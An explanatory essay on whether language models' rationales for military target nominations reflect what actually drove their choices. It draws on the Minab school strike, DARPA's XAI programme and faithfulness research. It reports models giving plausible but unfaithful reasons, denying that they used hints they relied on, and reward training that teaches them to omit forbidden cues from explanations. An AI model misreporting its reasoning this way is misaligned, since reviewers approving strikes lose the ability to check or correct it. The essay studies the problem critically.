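# Unfaithful after-the-fact explanations from language models in targeting and other high-stakes recommendations

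## How a language model comes to justify a target

A large language model is a computer program that takes a written prompt and produces the words likely to come next, so it can write both a recommendation and the reasons for it. An analyst who asks such a program which of six buildings deserves attention first will usually get a choice and a paragraph of reasons. That paragraph may describe what produced the choice, or it may list reasons that had little or no part in it, and the two kinds of explanation can look alike.

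Researchers have studied this gap mostly with civilian material, but armed forces have begun to use the same models in software that proposes targets. Here, a rationale means the reasons a model writes for its recommendation, at any point and in any form. An officer who must approve or reject a proposed strike needs to know what a rationale is evidence of, which depends first on how the model generates it.

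### From prompt to answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, it runs all the text so far through many layers of arithmetic to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token based on these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A two-hundred-word answer takes a few hundred such passes. The loop has no separate stage for looking up a fact or settling a decision. In *When a Guess Becomes a Target*, a commentary on military AI, Daitzman describes a language model as a prediction engine that generates what is likely, rather than a database of verified facts.

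Suppose a prompt lists six buildings, A to F, and the model answers "C". Something in the prompt, perhaps a phrase in a report, the order of the list or a name, made that token more probable than the other five letters. That influence took the form of a very large set of numbers inside the model, with no wording attached. If the analyst then types "Why C?", the software adds the question to the conversation and the model generates text as before. It produces a likely continuation of a conversation in which the answer was C and someone has asked for reasons, without any component transcribing the earlier calculation.

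While it writes an explanation, the model still draws on the numbers it computed earlier in the conversation, so information about what determined the choice may be available, and the explanation may report it correctly. Training gives only weak reason to expect an accurate report. Developers first train a model to predict text that people have written, then adjust it towards answers that human raters or automatic graders score highly. A grader who reads only the explanation cannot compare it with the calculation, so a convincing account of a choice can score as highly as an accurate one.

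Many current products use reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. The practice grew out of a finding by Wei and colleagues, which *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts, that models do much better on complex problems when they write out intermediate steps. Unlike a later explanation, a trace can change the answer, because its tokens are already part of the text when the model computes that answer, just as the carried digits in a long multiplication change the product. But the original prompt is part of the text too, and the model can draw its answer straight from the prompt, with little contribution from the trace. The position of the reasons, before or after the answer, therefore does not show whether they influenced it. Many products also replace the trace with a shortened rewrite, the reasoning summary, and reviewers normally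 read the final justification, which is the explanation inside the answer itself.

### Faithful, plausible and post-hoc

A rationale is faithful if it reports what actually influenced the model's output. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* defines faithfulness in nearly the same way, in terms of the causal factors behind an output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, say the written reasoning should reflect the model's underlying reasoning well enough to support responsible use. That qualification matters for targeting because no rationale could list every influence on a calculation as large as the model's. A reviewer needs the rationale to include every influence that would have changed the decision to approve.

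A rationale is plausible if it convinces a reader, so plausibility depends on the reader as well as on the text. An analyst who knows the district may reject a rationale that satisfies a lawyer who does not know it.

A rationale can be plausible or faithful without being both. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes experiments by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 in which models often changed their predictions because of irrelevant cues, such as a new order for the options in a multiple-choice question. The models still wrote plausible reasons for their answers, but these were unfaithful because they hid the real cause. If one of those models had instead written, "I chose this option because of its place in the list," the rationale would have been faithful but unconvincing as a reason for the answer.

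Faithfulness is separate from correctness, so a model can explain a right answer unfaithfully or faithfully report false grounds. If a database wrongly lists a building as a barracks, a model that relied on the entry and cited it would give a faithful explanation for a wrong conclusion.

A post-hoc rationale is written to fit an answer already settled on other grounds. It can come before or after the answer in the text. A reasoning trace that precedes the answer may be post-hoc if the prompt had in effect already fixed the answer, and according to *Opening the Black Box*, recent studies find that this is frequently true of chains of thought. A justification that follows the answer is not always post-hoc in this sense, since it may report the answer's real grounds. The survey also covers silent error correction, in which a model makes a mistake in its written steps and then reaches a correct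 result without amending them, so the written steps did not lead to the answer.

Researchers disagree about how much findings like these prove. Barez and colleagues conclude that the rationales current techniques produce can mislead, and that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, against this view, that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint the experimenters planted. The dispute is partly about whether such an omission shows that an explanation is unfaithful. Simply asking the model whether a cue mattered has already failed as a remedy in experiments. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* cites cases in which reasoning models denied seeing any hint in the question while demonstrably using it. All of this evidence comes from civilian test questions.

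### Language models in targeting in 2026

Armed forces use language models in decision-support systems, software that analyses data and recommends actions to a human who decides. Such software can produce a target nomination, a proposal that a person or object be considered for attack. A reviewer, who may be an analyst, a lawyer or a commander, then accepts or rejects it.

In March 2026 a US Defense Department official described to MIT Technology Review a possible use of generative AI in this process, in which a model would rank a list of possible targets and humans would vet the ranking. It is harder to establish what the United States actually does, and most public accounts concern one platform, the Maven Smart System, which the data-analytics company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) describes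 software that merges satellite imagery, drone feeds, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface, classifies targets, recommends weapons and generates strike packages. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US Army corps using Maven did with a team of 20 what had taken 2,000 people in 2003. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, in the war the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, their forces struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. The Pentagon made Maven a formal "program of record" in March, a status that *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) interprets as long-term.

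Maven is not itself a language model. Much of its work consists of detecting objects in images and merging data, and those functions produce labels and coordinates, with no prose reasons. The language model that press reports connect with it is Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, and Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) places Claude as one part of a much larger system. (CENTCOM is US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.)

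Accounts of Claude's role vary widely. The New York Times, as relayed by Futurism, reported that Claude works with Maven to "identify points of interest for military intelligence officers". The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in NDTV's *How Anthropic's Claude AI Helped US Bomb Iran*, listed intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battle scenarios. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) cites several sources familiar with US operations who said that tools like Claude sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, said that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

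The most relevant claim comes from Military Times, which describes Claude as ranking targets by strategic importance and "drafting automated legal justifications for each strike". If that is accurate, a language model has been writing reasons for attack in a live war. However, the article gives no source for the claim, and the other accounts mention flagging and ranking but no legal drafting. The claim is best treated as unconfirmed.

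In March, the Pentagon called for Anthropic's technology, which includes Claude, to be removed from military operations within six months after a dispute between the company and the administration, according to CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a law blog article, reports that Maven now includes Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Daitzman examined the reporting on a sworn declaration involving xAI and found that it did not establish that Grok had selected targets or authorised strikes.

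Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions," as Lyngaas reports, but planning documents point towards a smaller role for people. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* carried Bloomberg News's findings from its review of a revision of US targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The revision describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The monitor would then have less time for each proposal and would rely more on the reasons attached to it. According to the same doctrine, relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas".

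### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times reported at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12, citing UN and Iranian officials. A UN mission later counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation and had been inside the same perimeter until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had checked it.

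The Pentagon had still not announced the results of its inquiry in late November, according to *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, Wattan News Agency's Arabic digest of O'Connor's article. Public knowledge of the inquiry comes largely from unnamed officials. Their accounts agree most on the role of outdated intelligence, and every failure they describe could have happened without a language model. Futurism, relaying the New York Times, reports a preliminary finding that CENTCOM officers created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Washington Post (2026), citing a US official and a person familiar with the targeting, reported that the initial investigation pointed to an American strike, probably through an intelligence error. According to a Los Angeles Times account summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier,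 but investigators found that the note had been missed. In July CNN cited three sources who said that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that target information was badly out of date, a report relayed by Libnanews (2026).

Reports conflict on whether AI was to blame for the school strike. Early in the inquiry, investigators were examining whether any AI model was at fault, but officials told the New York Times that this was "unlikely", according to Gizmodo. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. But according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026), Bloomberg reported in September that "an overreliance on AI" was among the causes, alongside flawed intelligence and outdated imagery, and that some CENTCOM personnel had relied too heavily on Maven to select targets.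 EconoTimes adds that, in Bloomberg's account, Maven recommended the school site. Palantir responded that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

Even if Bloomberg is right, its account concerns Maven, and a recommendation from Maven could rest on an outdated database label or on image detection. The claim that Claude or any other language model proposed the school, or wrote reasons for striking it, remains conjecture. In late October the retired general David Petraeus gave his opinion that a human had made the final decision. Iran's envoy told the UN Security Council on 24 November that the United States had used Maven and Claude on the day of the strike to prioritise targets and supply coordinates, but Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026) shows that he was relying on published reports.

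A November test by the evaluation company Vals used the same school. Its researchers gave several models satellite photographs from 2024 and 2025 that showed the wall between the school and the compound, and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 per cent of trials when told that the images were real, and in 72 per cent when told that they came from a video game. IBTimes UK notes that the simulations did not establish that any tested model had a part in the February strike. Opus 5.5 could not have had one, since Reuters reported its launch in September. The test shows that a current model can propose a school as a target despite evidence to the contrary, but not what reasons the model would have given.

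Better records might not settle such questions. After a man was killed in US strikes on Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a military spokesperson told Airwars, which investigates civilian harm, that the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine-learning algorithms. There is similar uncertainty about a near miss this year. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how the US military began to act on a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Wattan News Agency's summary attributes the false information to AI but does not identify the kind of system.

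### Compound C, an invented example

No real target nomination is open to inspection along with its rationale, so this section uses an entirely invented case.

An analyst gives a language-model assistant a prompt that describes six walled compounds, A to F, and asks which one to nominate. The prompt contains recent reporting on each compound and an old watch list of names. The assistant recommends compound C. Its final justification cites a note on drone video, an intercepted telephone call and an informant's account. All three documents are in the prompt, and each supports the sentence that cites it. But the assistant chose C over the other compounds because the owner's family name matches a name on the watch list. The justification mentions neither the name nor the list.

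The rationale is plausible but unfaithful. It is also post-hoc, because the model fitted the three reports to a choice already determined by the name. The name is an unstated cue, meaning an input that changed the output but does not appear in the rationale. A reviewer who opens the three reports will find that they support the claims, but that doesn't establish citation faithfulness, which is whether the model relied on the sources it cites.

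The reader knows about the name only because it is stipulated in the example. The reviewer has the recommendation, the justification and perhaps the prompt, and could look for the cue with a counterfactual test, which involves changing one input, keeping the rest fixed and asking again. If the analyst replaces the owner's name with one that is not on the list and the assistant now picks compound E, the name mattered, even if the justification left it out. If the answer stays C, that name probably did not decide it, though another unstated cue may have. Because the software samples tokens from a probability distribution, the analyst would have to run both versions several times before concluding much from a difference.

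The example leaves open what is inside compound C. It may hold weapons, in which case the assistant has nominated a military objective for a reason nobody examined. Or it may be the home of a family that shares a surname with someone a previous analyst thought worth watching.

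## The case for explanations as a means of human control

If the reviewer of compound C had known that it was nominated because of a surname, they could have asked whether the owner was the man on the watch list or only shared his name. Without knowing the reason, they can accept or reject the recommendation but cannot question the reasoning behind it. Some military lawyers and engineers argue more generally that a human who cannot learn why a system chose a target cannot exercise judgment over the choice, so any system that recommends targets should come with explanations.

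The rule rests on the view that an approval is a decision only if the person giving it could have found a reason to refuse. A reviewer can find some reasons by looking at the target, such as a playground in a photograph. Others lie in how the system reached its recommendation, such as its use of an outdated database entry or a pattern of phone calls that shopkeepers share with fighters. Looking at the building again may not reveal these, and a reviewer with hundreds of nominations to get through has little time to rebuild each case from raw data. On this view, a reviewer who approves a recommendation without access to the system's reasons exercises little judgment.

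### Targeting law and the black box

Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, makes the legal argument in *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), an article for the Lieber Institute, the academy's centre on the law of war. Many states agree that military AI must comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Sullivan asks how well that law's standards fit systems that even their designers do not fully understand.

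He gives several reasons why these systems are opaque. Armed forces conceal how their targeting software works, which he accepts they should, and few members of the public could follow the technical details anyway. He thinks the deepest problem is a mismatch between human thought and the workings of neural networks, which include language models. One prediction can involve millions of mathematical operations, and a person who traced them all would still find them unintelligible. A complete record of the calculation would therefore not help a commander unless someone or something translated it, and the translation could be wrong.

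Sullivan then points out that law depends heavily on explanations. Police officers must set out the evidence for an arrest, and judges write opinions to justify their rulings. A false explanation can still persuade, but Sullivan writes that in the law of war the legality of an act frequently "turns on the veracity of a proffered explanation".

Sullivan applies the point to three targeting rules. One of them, distinction, requires attackers to use reasonable judgment to tell military targets from civilians. He sees the most promise for AI here, because software that finds patterns in vast amounts of data may prove more accurate than people. The difficulty is in identifying civilians who take a direct part in hostilities. A US naval handbook that he quotes offers no fixed definition of direct participation and tells combatants to make "an honest determination" from the facts available. A commander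 who does not know the facts behind a system's output can hardly make that determination.

Proportionality requires a commander to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the concrete and direct military advantage of the attack. Sullivan grants that software may estimate civilian harm with impressive accuracy, but military advantage is harder to estimate because it depends on strategic aims that shift during a conflict. The value of destroying a bridge, for example, depends on where each side plans to move next. Sullivan cites Canada's position that a commander needs an "honest and reasonable expectation" that the attack will contribute, and Germany's that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible. If a black-box system has already done some of the weighing, the commander has lost control over part of the assessment and may not know which part. Using a model to rank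 possible targets, as a US official described in March 2026, would raise this problem because a ranking by priority includes a judgment about military advantage.

The rules on precautions require attackers to verify that a target is a military objective and to take "constant care" to spare civilians. Sullivan argues that a commander cannot easily verify a target without knowing what information led to its nomination and how the system weighed that information.

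His three rules do not all support the same remedy. For verification, the commander mostly needs the information behind the nomination, which a system could supply as documents. Proportionality concerns how the commander weighs civilian harm against military advantage. If Germany is right that military advantage cannot be calculated, even a perfect account of the system's calculation would mainly show the commander that they must do the weighing again. The proportionality argument is therefore at least as much a reason not to delegate the judgment as a reason to explain it.

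Sullivan believes governments are moving the wrong way on explainability. NATO's first AI strategy listed "Explainability and Traceability" among its principles, but the revised strategy set no goals for achieving explainability. The US-led Political Declaration on military AI of November 2023 left the word out and asked only for transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. He attributes the change partly to the rush that followed ChatGPT and partly to a belief that more accurate systems must be harder to explain. Commanders also want more targets to choose from. Israeli officials credited one AI system, Habsora, with raising the number of targets found in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day. Sullivan predicts that using systems nobody understands will "inexorably lead to catastrophe", but his legal argument cannot establish this. He also does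 not discuss systems that give fluent but inaccurate accounts of their weighing.

### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

Sullivan's main precedent is the Explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. DARPA formulated the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website for the programme's software toolkit. The programme's manager, Gunning (2016), told prospective bidders in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that users could not tell why a system had done one thing and not another, when it would succeed or fail, when to trust it, or how to correct its errors.

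The reasons for the programme were military. Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* describes an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from software that searches large collections of data. The analyst must decide which ones to report as evidence and which to pursue. The software often raises false alarms, and its performance can decline as conditions drift away from those in its training data. The second user is an operator who sends out an autonomous vehicle and has to know how it will behave. In May 2022, after the research had ended, the Pentagon's test office gave the same rationale in DOT&E's *XAI*, which calls explainable AI "essential" if soldiers are to understand, appropriately trust and manage machine partners.

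DARPA set problems in two areas that matched these users. In the data-analytics track, a system classified events in images, video and other material, for example two trucks at a loading point, and explained why it had flagged an item. The analyst then decided what to do with the item. In the autonomy track, a system learned by trial and error to carry out simulated missions, such as flying a drone, and explained its behaviour in a review afterwards. The operator then decided which tasks to delegate to it in future. The analytics track is the closer parallel to target nomination.

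Eleven teams from universities and companies built systems, at an expected cost of $800,000 to $2 million per team each year. A twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. Most test problems were civilian, including driving videos, the strategy game StarCraft, films of people cooking and questions about photographs. One team, led by the research company PARC, planned to test its drone interface on drone operators and analysts.

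### The explanations the teams built

Older AI systems followed explicit logical rules and could print the steps of their inference. Gunning and Aha note that these traces did not satisfy users, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not by itself an adequate explanation. Such a trace could be faithful and still be of little use to its reader. The neural networks that replaced rule-based systems did not provide even a trace of this kind.

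DARPA pursued several strategies. Some teams built interpretable models, such as decision trees, whose structure a person can read directly. Others used model induction, which probes a finished system from the outside and fits a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way. Early in the programme, its manager told AFCEA, a military communications association, that the simpler model might not match the exact algorithm inside the black box. A third strategy, deep explanation, altered the neural network or added a component that generated explanations. One variant trained a second network to write explanations without identifying the features that the first network had used. The second network could therefore produce sensible reasons that had nothing to do with the original decision.

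Users saw these explanations in many forms. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a progress update, included a caption that identified a bird as a downy woodpecker by its black and white colouring and the red spot on its crown. The Rutgers team explained a label by example, placing a face classed as angry beside similar and dissimilar faces from the training data. Raytheon BBN matched individual units in its network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that a sentence explaining why something was a bicycle could draw on the units that had been active. Charles River Analytics ran a form of counterfactual test, adding and removing concepts and recording how the output changed, and turned the results into a narrative for the user.

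The team led by the University of California, Berkeley, dealt most directly with the difference between faithful and post-hoc rationales. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) distinguished introspective explanations, which draw on a system's internal state, from rationalisations, which justify its behaviour afterwards. Kim and colleagues wrote that rationalisations might help passengers accept a self-driving car but were less helpful for understanding what caused its behaviour.

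Their system's controller predicted acceleration and changes of course from dashboard video, giving more weight to some regions of each image than to others. A second network wrote sentences such as "the car slows down because the light is red". In one introspective version, the second network received the image regions exactly as the controller had weighted them. In another, it weighted the regions itself, but training penalised differences from the controller's weights. The version that produced rationalisations had no such penalty, so it could describe parts of the scene that had not affected the controller's predictions.

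Even the introspective versions learned their wording from online workers, who watched 6,984 clips, imagined themselves as driving instructors and wrote down what each driver did and why. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that these human explanations were often rationalisations, and that no one could obtain a true record of what the controller "was thinking". They judged the generated sentences by how well they matched the human ones, and the introspective versions generally did better. But if a car stopped at a red light, "because the light is red" would score well even if the controller had braked for the vehicle in front.

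### What the user studies measured

DARPA's evaluation design called for four conditions: no explanations, partial explanations, full explanations, and a conventional system as a baseline. Gunning and Aha list five measures of how well an explanation works. Judges would compare the explanation's features with criteria for a good one, and users would rate how complete, useful, accurate and satisfying they found it. Researchers would also test whether users understood the system well enough to predict its behaviour in new situations, whether they did their task better, and whether they knew when to trust the system.

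User satisfaction is the furthest of these measures from faithfulness. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), by the programme's psychology team, defines it as the degree to which users "feel that they understand" a system, and a plausible but false explanation can produce that feeling. A judge with a checklist is not much better placed to detect a false explanation, because the judge also sees only the explanation.

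Prediction is a better test. If people who have read the explanations can forecast a system's next choice more accurately than people who saw only its outputs, they have learned something true about the system from the explanations. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), by the same team, cited a proposal that good explanations must be correct and must let users answer counterfactual questions about the AI. But a prediction score reflects a whole set of explanations, so users could learn that a classifier tends to fail on night-time images and still receive a false account of one particular decision. None of the five measures directly compared an individual explanation with the process that produced the output. The framework Gunning presented in 2016 had defined an explanation as something that "justifies" the recommendation, which it can do without describing what caused the recommendation.

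Researchers close to the programme, including Saenko of the Berkeley-led team, saw this gap. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) called evaluations by human judges "unfit" for establishing whether an explanation identifies the true cause of a decision. To find what influenced an image classifier's label, they hid random parts of a picture many times and recorded the classifier's confidence each time. A pixel's importance was the average confidence across the versions in which it stayed visible. For a photograph of sheep in which a classifier had also detected a cow, the resulting map showed that the mistake came from the one black sheep.

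Petsiuk and colleagues checked such maps by removing pixels in order of their supposed importance. If the map is right, the classifier's confidence should fall steeply, and no human has to judge whether the explanation looks reasonable. Altering an image can create false evidence, though. The classifier may label an oval patch on a plain background a balloon. Still, the method does test the property that DARPA's five measures left out.

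By 2021 the programme had tested its explanations on about 12,700 people, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a slide deck by Turek, the programme's later manager. Researchers supervised some 1,900 of them, and the other 10,800 took part unsupervised, for example through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Such testing is often missing from explainable-AI research, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory staff who reviewed more than 18,000 papers.

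Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions, but this preference is weak evidence that the explanations were accurate. Explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough for users to need help, and interpreting them could get in the way. They were most valuable in unusual cases and when the AI was wrong. Their value when the AI was wrong is the programme's best support for explanations as a means of control, because a reviewer most needs an explanation when the recommendation is bad. Turek also reported that letting users give a self-driving system advice raised their trust much more than explanations alone did, although more trust does not always mean better judgment.

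Two of Turek's examples suggest that some explanations were informative. Radiologists who saw example-based explanations of an algorithm that detects collapsed lungs could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could identify the condition. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon built a tool for finding classifiers that someone had sabotaged so that a hidden trigger in an image produced a wrong label. As of September 2020, a person using the tool outperformed the available automated detectors. The tool helped people discover the trigger, which was in effect an unstated cue.

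These were medical and computer-security tasks, and the slides give no effect sizes for the general findings. The results are less direct evidence about targeting than experiments in which soldiers are shown explanations. Engineers had also deliberately connected the explanations to the system's behaviour, by probing it or by choosing examples that represented what it had learned.

### When the explanation comes unprompted

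DARPA's teams started with systems that produced a label or a movement but gave no reasons, so someone had to decide what kind of explanation to add, build it, and connect it to the system. A language model gives reasons even if nobody has done that work.

In Kim and colleagues' terms, the reasons a language model gives could be introspective explanations or rationalisations. The model has an advantage over the Berkeley network that wrote explanations, because it made the choice itself and can still draw on the numbers behind it. But ordinary training has no equivalent of the Berkeley penalty, which held the explanation to the regions that had influenced the controller. The model also learned much about giving reasons from text in which people explained human decisions.

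Fluent explanations also make an explainability requirement easier to meet but less useful. In 2016 a developer had to solve a research problem to comply. Now a supplier can add an instruction to the prompt, and the software will give reasons for every nomination. NATO's original principle called for military AI to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". An unfaithful rationale can still be understandable, and a reviewer who receives one may be less aware that the real reasons are missing than a reviewer who receives none. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, warns commanders that language models can present wrong information with confidence, fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept a mistaken recommendation.

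Despite these difficulties, the commander in Sullivan's argument still needs to know the basis for a nomination. But the case for explanations also requires that the rationale carry information about the choice. A reviewer who has read it should be better at catching bad nominations, and at predicting what would change the recommendation, than one who has only the recommendation and the evidence.

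DARPA researchers' methods suggest how to look for this. In the invented case, the analyst could remove the drone note, the intercepted call and the informant's account from the prompt and ask again. The assistant would still choose compound C, because the owner's name would still match the watch list, and the analyst would learn that the cited reports had not determined the choice. Advocates of explanation need real systems to change their recommendations when someone removes the cited grounds, and to keep them when someone removes material the explanation did not mention.

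## The case against trusting fluent explanations

Critics doubt that a reviewer can learn anything about how a model chose from its rationale. If the analyst asks the same assistant to justify nominating compound E, which it did not recommend, it will probably write a paragraph as fluent as the one it wrote for compound C. The paragraph about C therefore shows that the model can write reasons for nominating C, but it is weak evidence that those reasons led to the nomination. On this view, a reviewer should give it no credit as an account of the choice until someone has tested it.

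### Convincing the reader and describing the model

The argument depends on distinguishing plausibility from faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers in language processing often confuse the two. They describe a judge who receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the program's actual reasoning. Because the prediction has legal consequences, they write, a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario".

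They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. Anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it, so human ratings measure only plausibility. By this reasoning, an experienced targeting officer's judgment that a rationale is plausible may be good evidence about the target but is not evidence that the rationale is faithful.

An explanation can help users make better decisions and still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights the words it supposedly relied on. When its answer is right, it highlights meaningful words at random, and when its answer is wrong, it highlights punctuation marks. The highlights would help users judge whether to trust an answer, but they would not show how the program reached it. Similarly, rationales that read badly whenever a nomination was bad would help reviewers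 catch errors. But a commander who had to verify a target from the information behind its nomination would still not have that information.

Any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of the calculation, so a critic who looks long enough will find a case where the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task and type of input. A model's rationales might be faithful enough to use when it sorts photographs of vehicles but not when it ranks compounds. One unfaithful rationale therefore does not discredit all of them, but faithfulness still has to be measured, and researchers have not agreed how. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an "open validation problem" and says that the available tests rest on different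 assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, applied the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations to language models that explain themselves. In their hypothetical case, a model estimates a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels. The physician accepts the estimate because these reasons make medical sense, but the model actually based it on something like the number of days since the patient's last visit. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, found that models answering medical questions gave explanations with misleading claims about which evidence had influenced their answers.

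Agarwal and colleagues think some explanations do not have to be faithful. A student who asks for the value of 5! learns more from 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 than from an account of how the model came up with 120. But they call for faithfulness in medicine, finance and law, and targeting is more like those fields than like tutoring.

Plausible explanations may tend to be more faithful, but even a strong correlation across models would not let a reviewer determine whether one convincing rationale was faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness on two sets of test questions, with larger models generally writing better explanations. The sample was small, and another language model, GPT-4o, assigned the plausibility scores.

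### What would count as an explanation

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) describes what better evidence would look like. The paper is about models used to explain human decisions, such as why people accept some gambles and refuse others, so applying it to a model's own nominations extends its argument.

Wang distinguishes between predicting people's decisions, generating rationales for them, and explaining them, which researchers often treat as one achievement. Accuracy on new cases shows that a model can predict decisions, and readers can judge whether its rationales are coherent and plausible. But a model explains a decision only if its account tracks what actually produced it. A model that predicts well and then makes up a plausible account would pass the first two tests without explaining anything. Wang considers reasoning traces that improve a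 model's predictions stronger evidence, but such a trace can still be a rationalisation that fits the outcome.

A targeting system's good record is a reason to trust its choices, and its clear prose shows that it can write clearly. If its explanation is that it nominated a compound because of an intercepted call, neither is evidence that the call was the reason.

Wang's standard of proof has four parts. Researchers must say what the explanation is supposed to track, such as a rule, a preference or the use of a particular piece of information. They must show that the evidence would not fit a weaker rival account equally well, such as a program that receives the decision and then writes reasons for it. They must use a test suited to the claim. For example, if people supposedly reject a gamble because they dislike losses, researchers can present the same outcomes as gains and see whether the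 explanation predicts any change in their choices. Finally, they can credit the explanation only for the task and population they tested.

A supplier could test the claim that its targeting assistant's rationales identify the documents behind each nomination. It would give a second copy of the model the same documents and the finished nomination, and ask the copy to write reasons. Then it would remove documents from the assistant's input one at a time and record which removals changed the nomination. If the assistant's rationales predicted those changes no better than the copy's, the test would give no reason to trust them as explanations. If they predicted the changes better, that trust would extend only to that version of the model and that type of prompt.

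The standard should be easier to meet when a model explains its own nomination than when it explains a person's choice. The explanation of a choice has to match something in the person's mind, but the explanation of a nomination only has to match the model's calculation, which analysts can rerun as often as they like.

Wang also considers the objection that a rationale counts as an explanation if it helps its reader understand or contest a decision. Wang accepts this for text that serves users but gives scientific credit only to accounts that track causes. Another objection is that people also explain themselves selectively or after the fact. Wang replies that cognitive scientists do not assume such reports automatically reveal causes.

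### Why training favours plausible text

Models' explanations sound human by default because models learn from human writing. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that rewarding answers for seeming coherent to raters then makes the explanations less faithful.

Developers often use a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human raters, based only on the text. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) tested the effect of such rewards. In one task, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 was told not to rely on stereotypes when choosing a pronoun for a sentence that mentioned someone's occupation. The researchers measured the occupation's influence by replacing it with a neutral term such as "person".

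Choosing the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 16, instead of taking a single answer, raised the share of stereotypical choices from 56.7 to 72.4 per cent. The gap between the original and neutral sentences grew from 7.6 to 20.9 percentage points, but the share of explanations that acknowledged the occupation rose only from 23.3 to 30.3 per cent.

In the other task, the model solved algebra problems with the solution in view but was told not to use it. The reward model scored correct answers lower when the explanation acknowledged the solution than when it did not. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 responses raised accuracy from 75.2 to 93.6 per cent, while acknowledgements fell from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent. Much of that gain probably did not come from copying, since the advantage of having the solution in view shrank slightly, so the pronoun task is the clearer evidence. Ferreira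 and colleagues made misleading explanations less common in both tasks by giving the reward model information about whether the forbidden material had changed the answer. Without such a check, a targeting assistant told to ignore surnames could learn to leave them out of its rationales while still using them.

Developers can also reward only correct answers and leave the reasoning ungraded, but the results are mixed. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models trained this way mention cues more often than models whose reasoning a reward model graded, but that the improvement levels off. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that the faithfulness of vision-language models generally fell when they were trained for accuracy.

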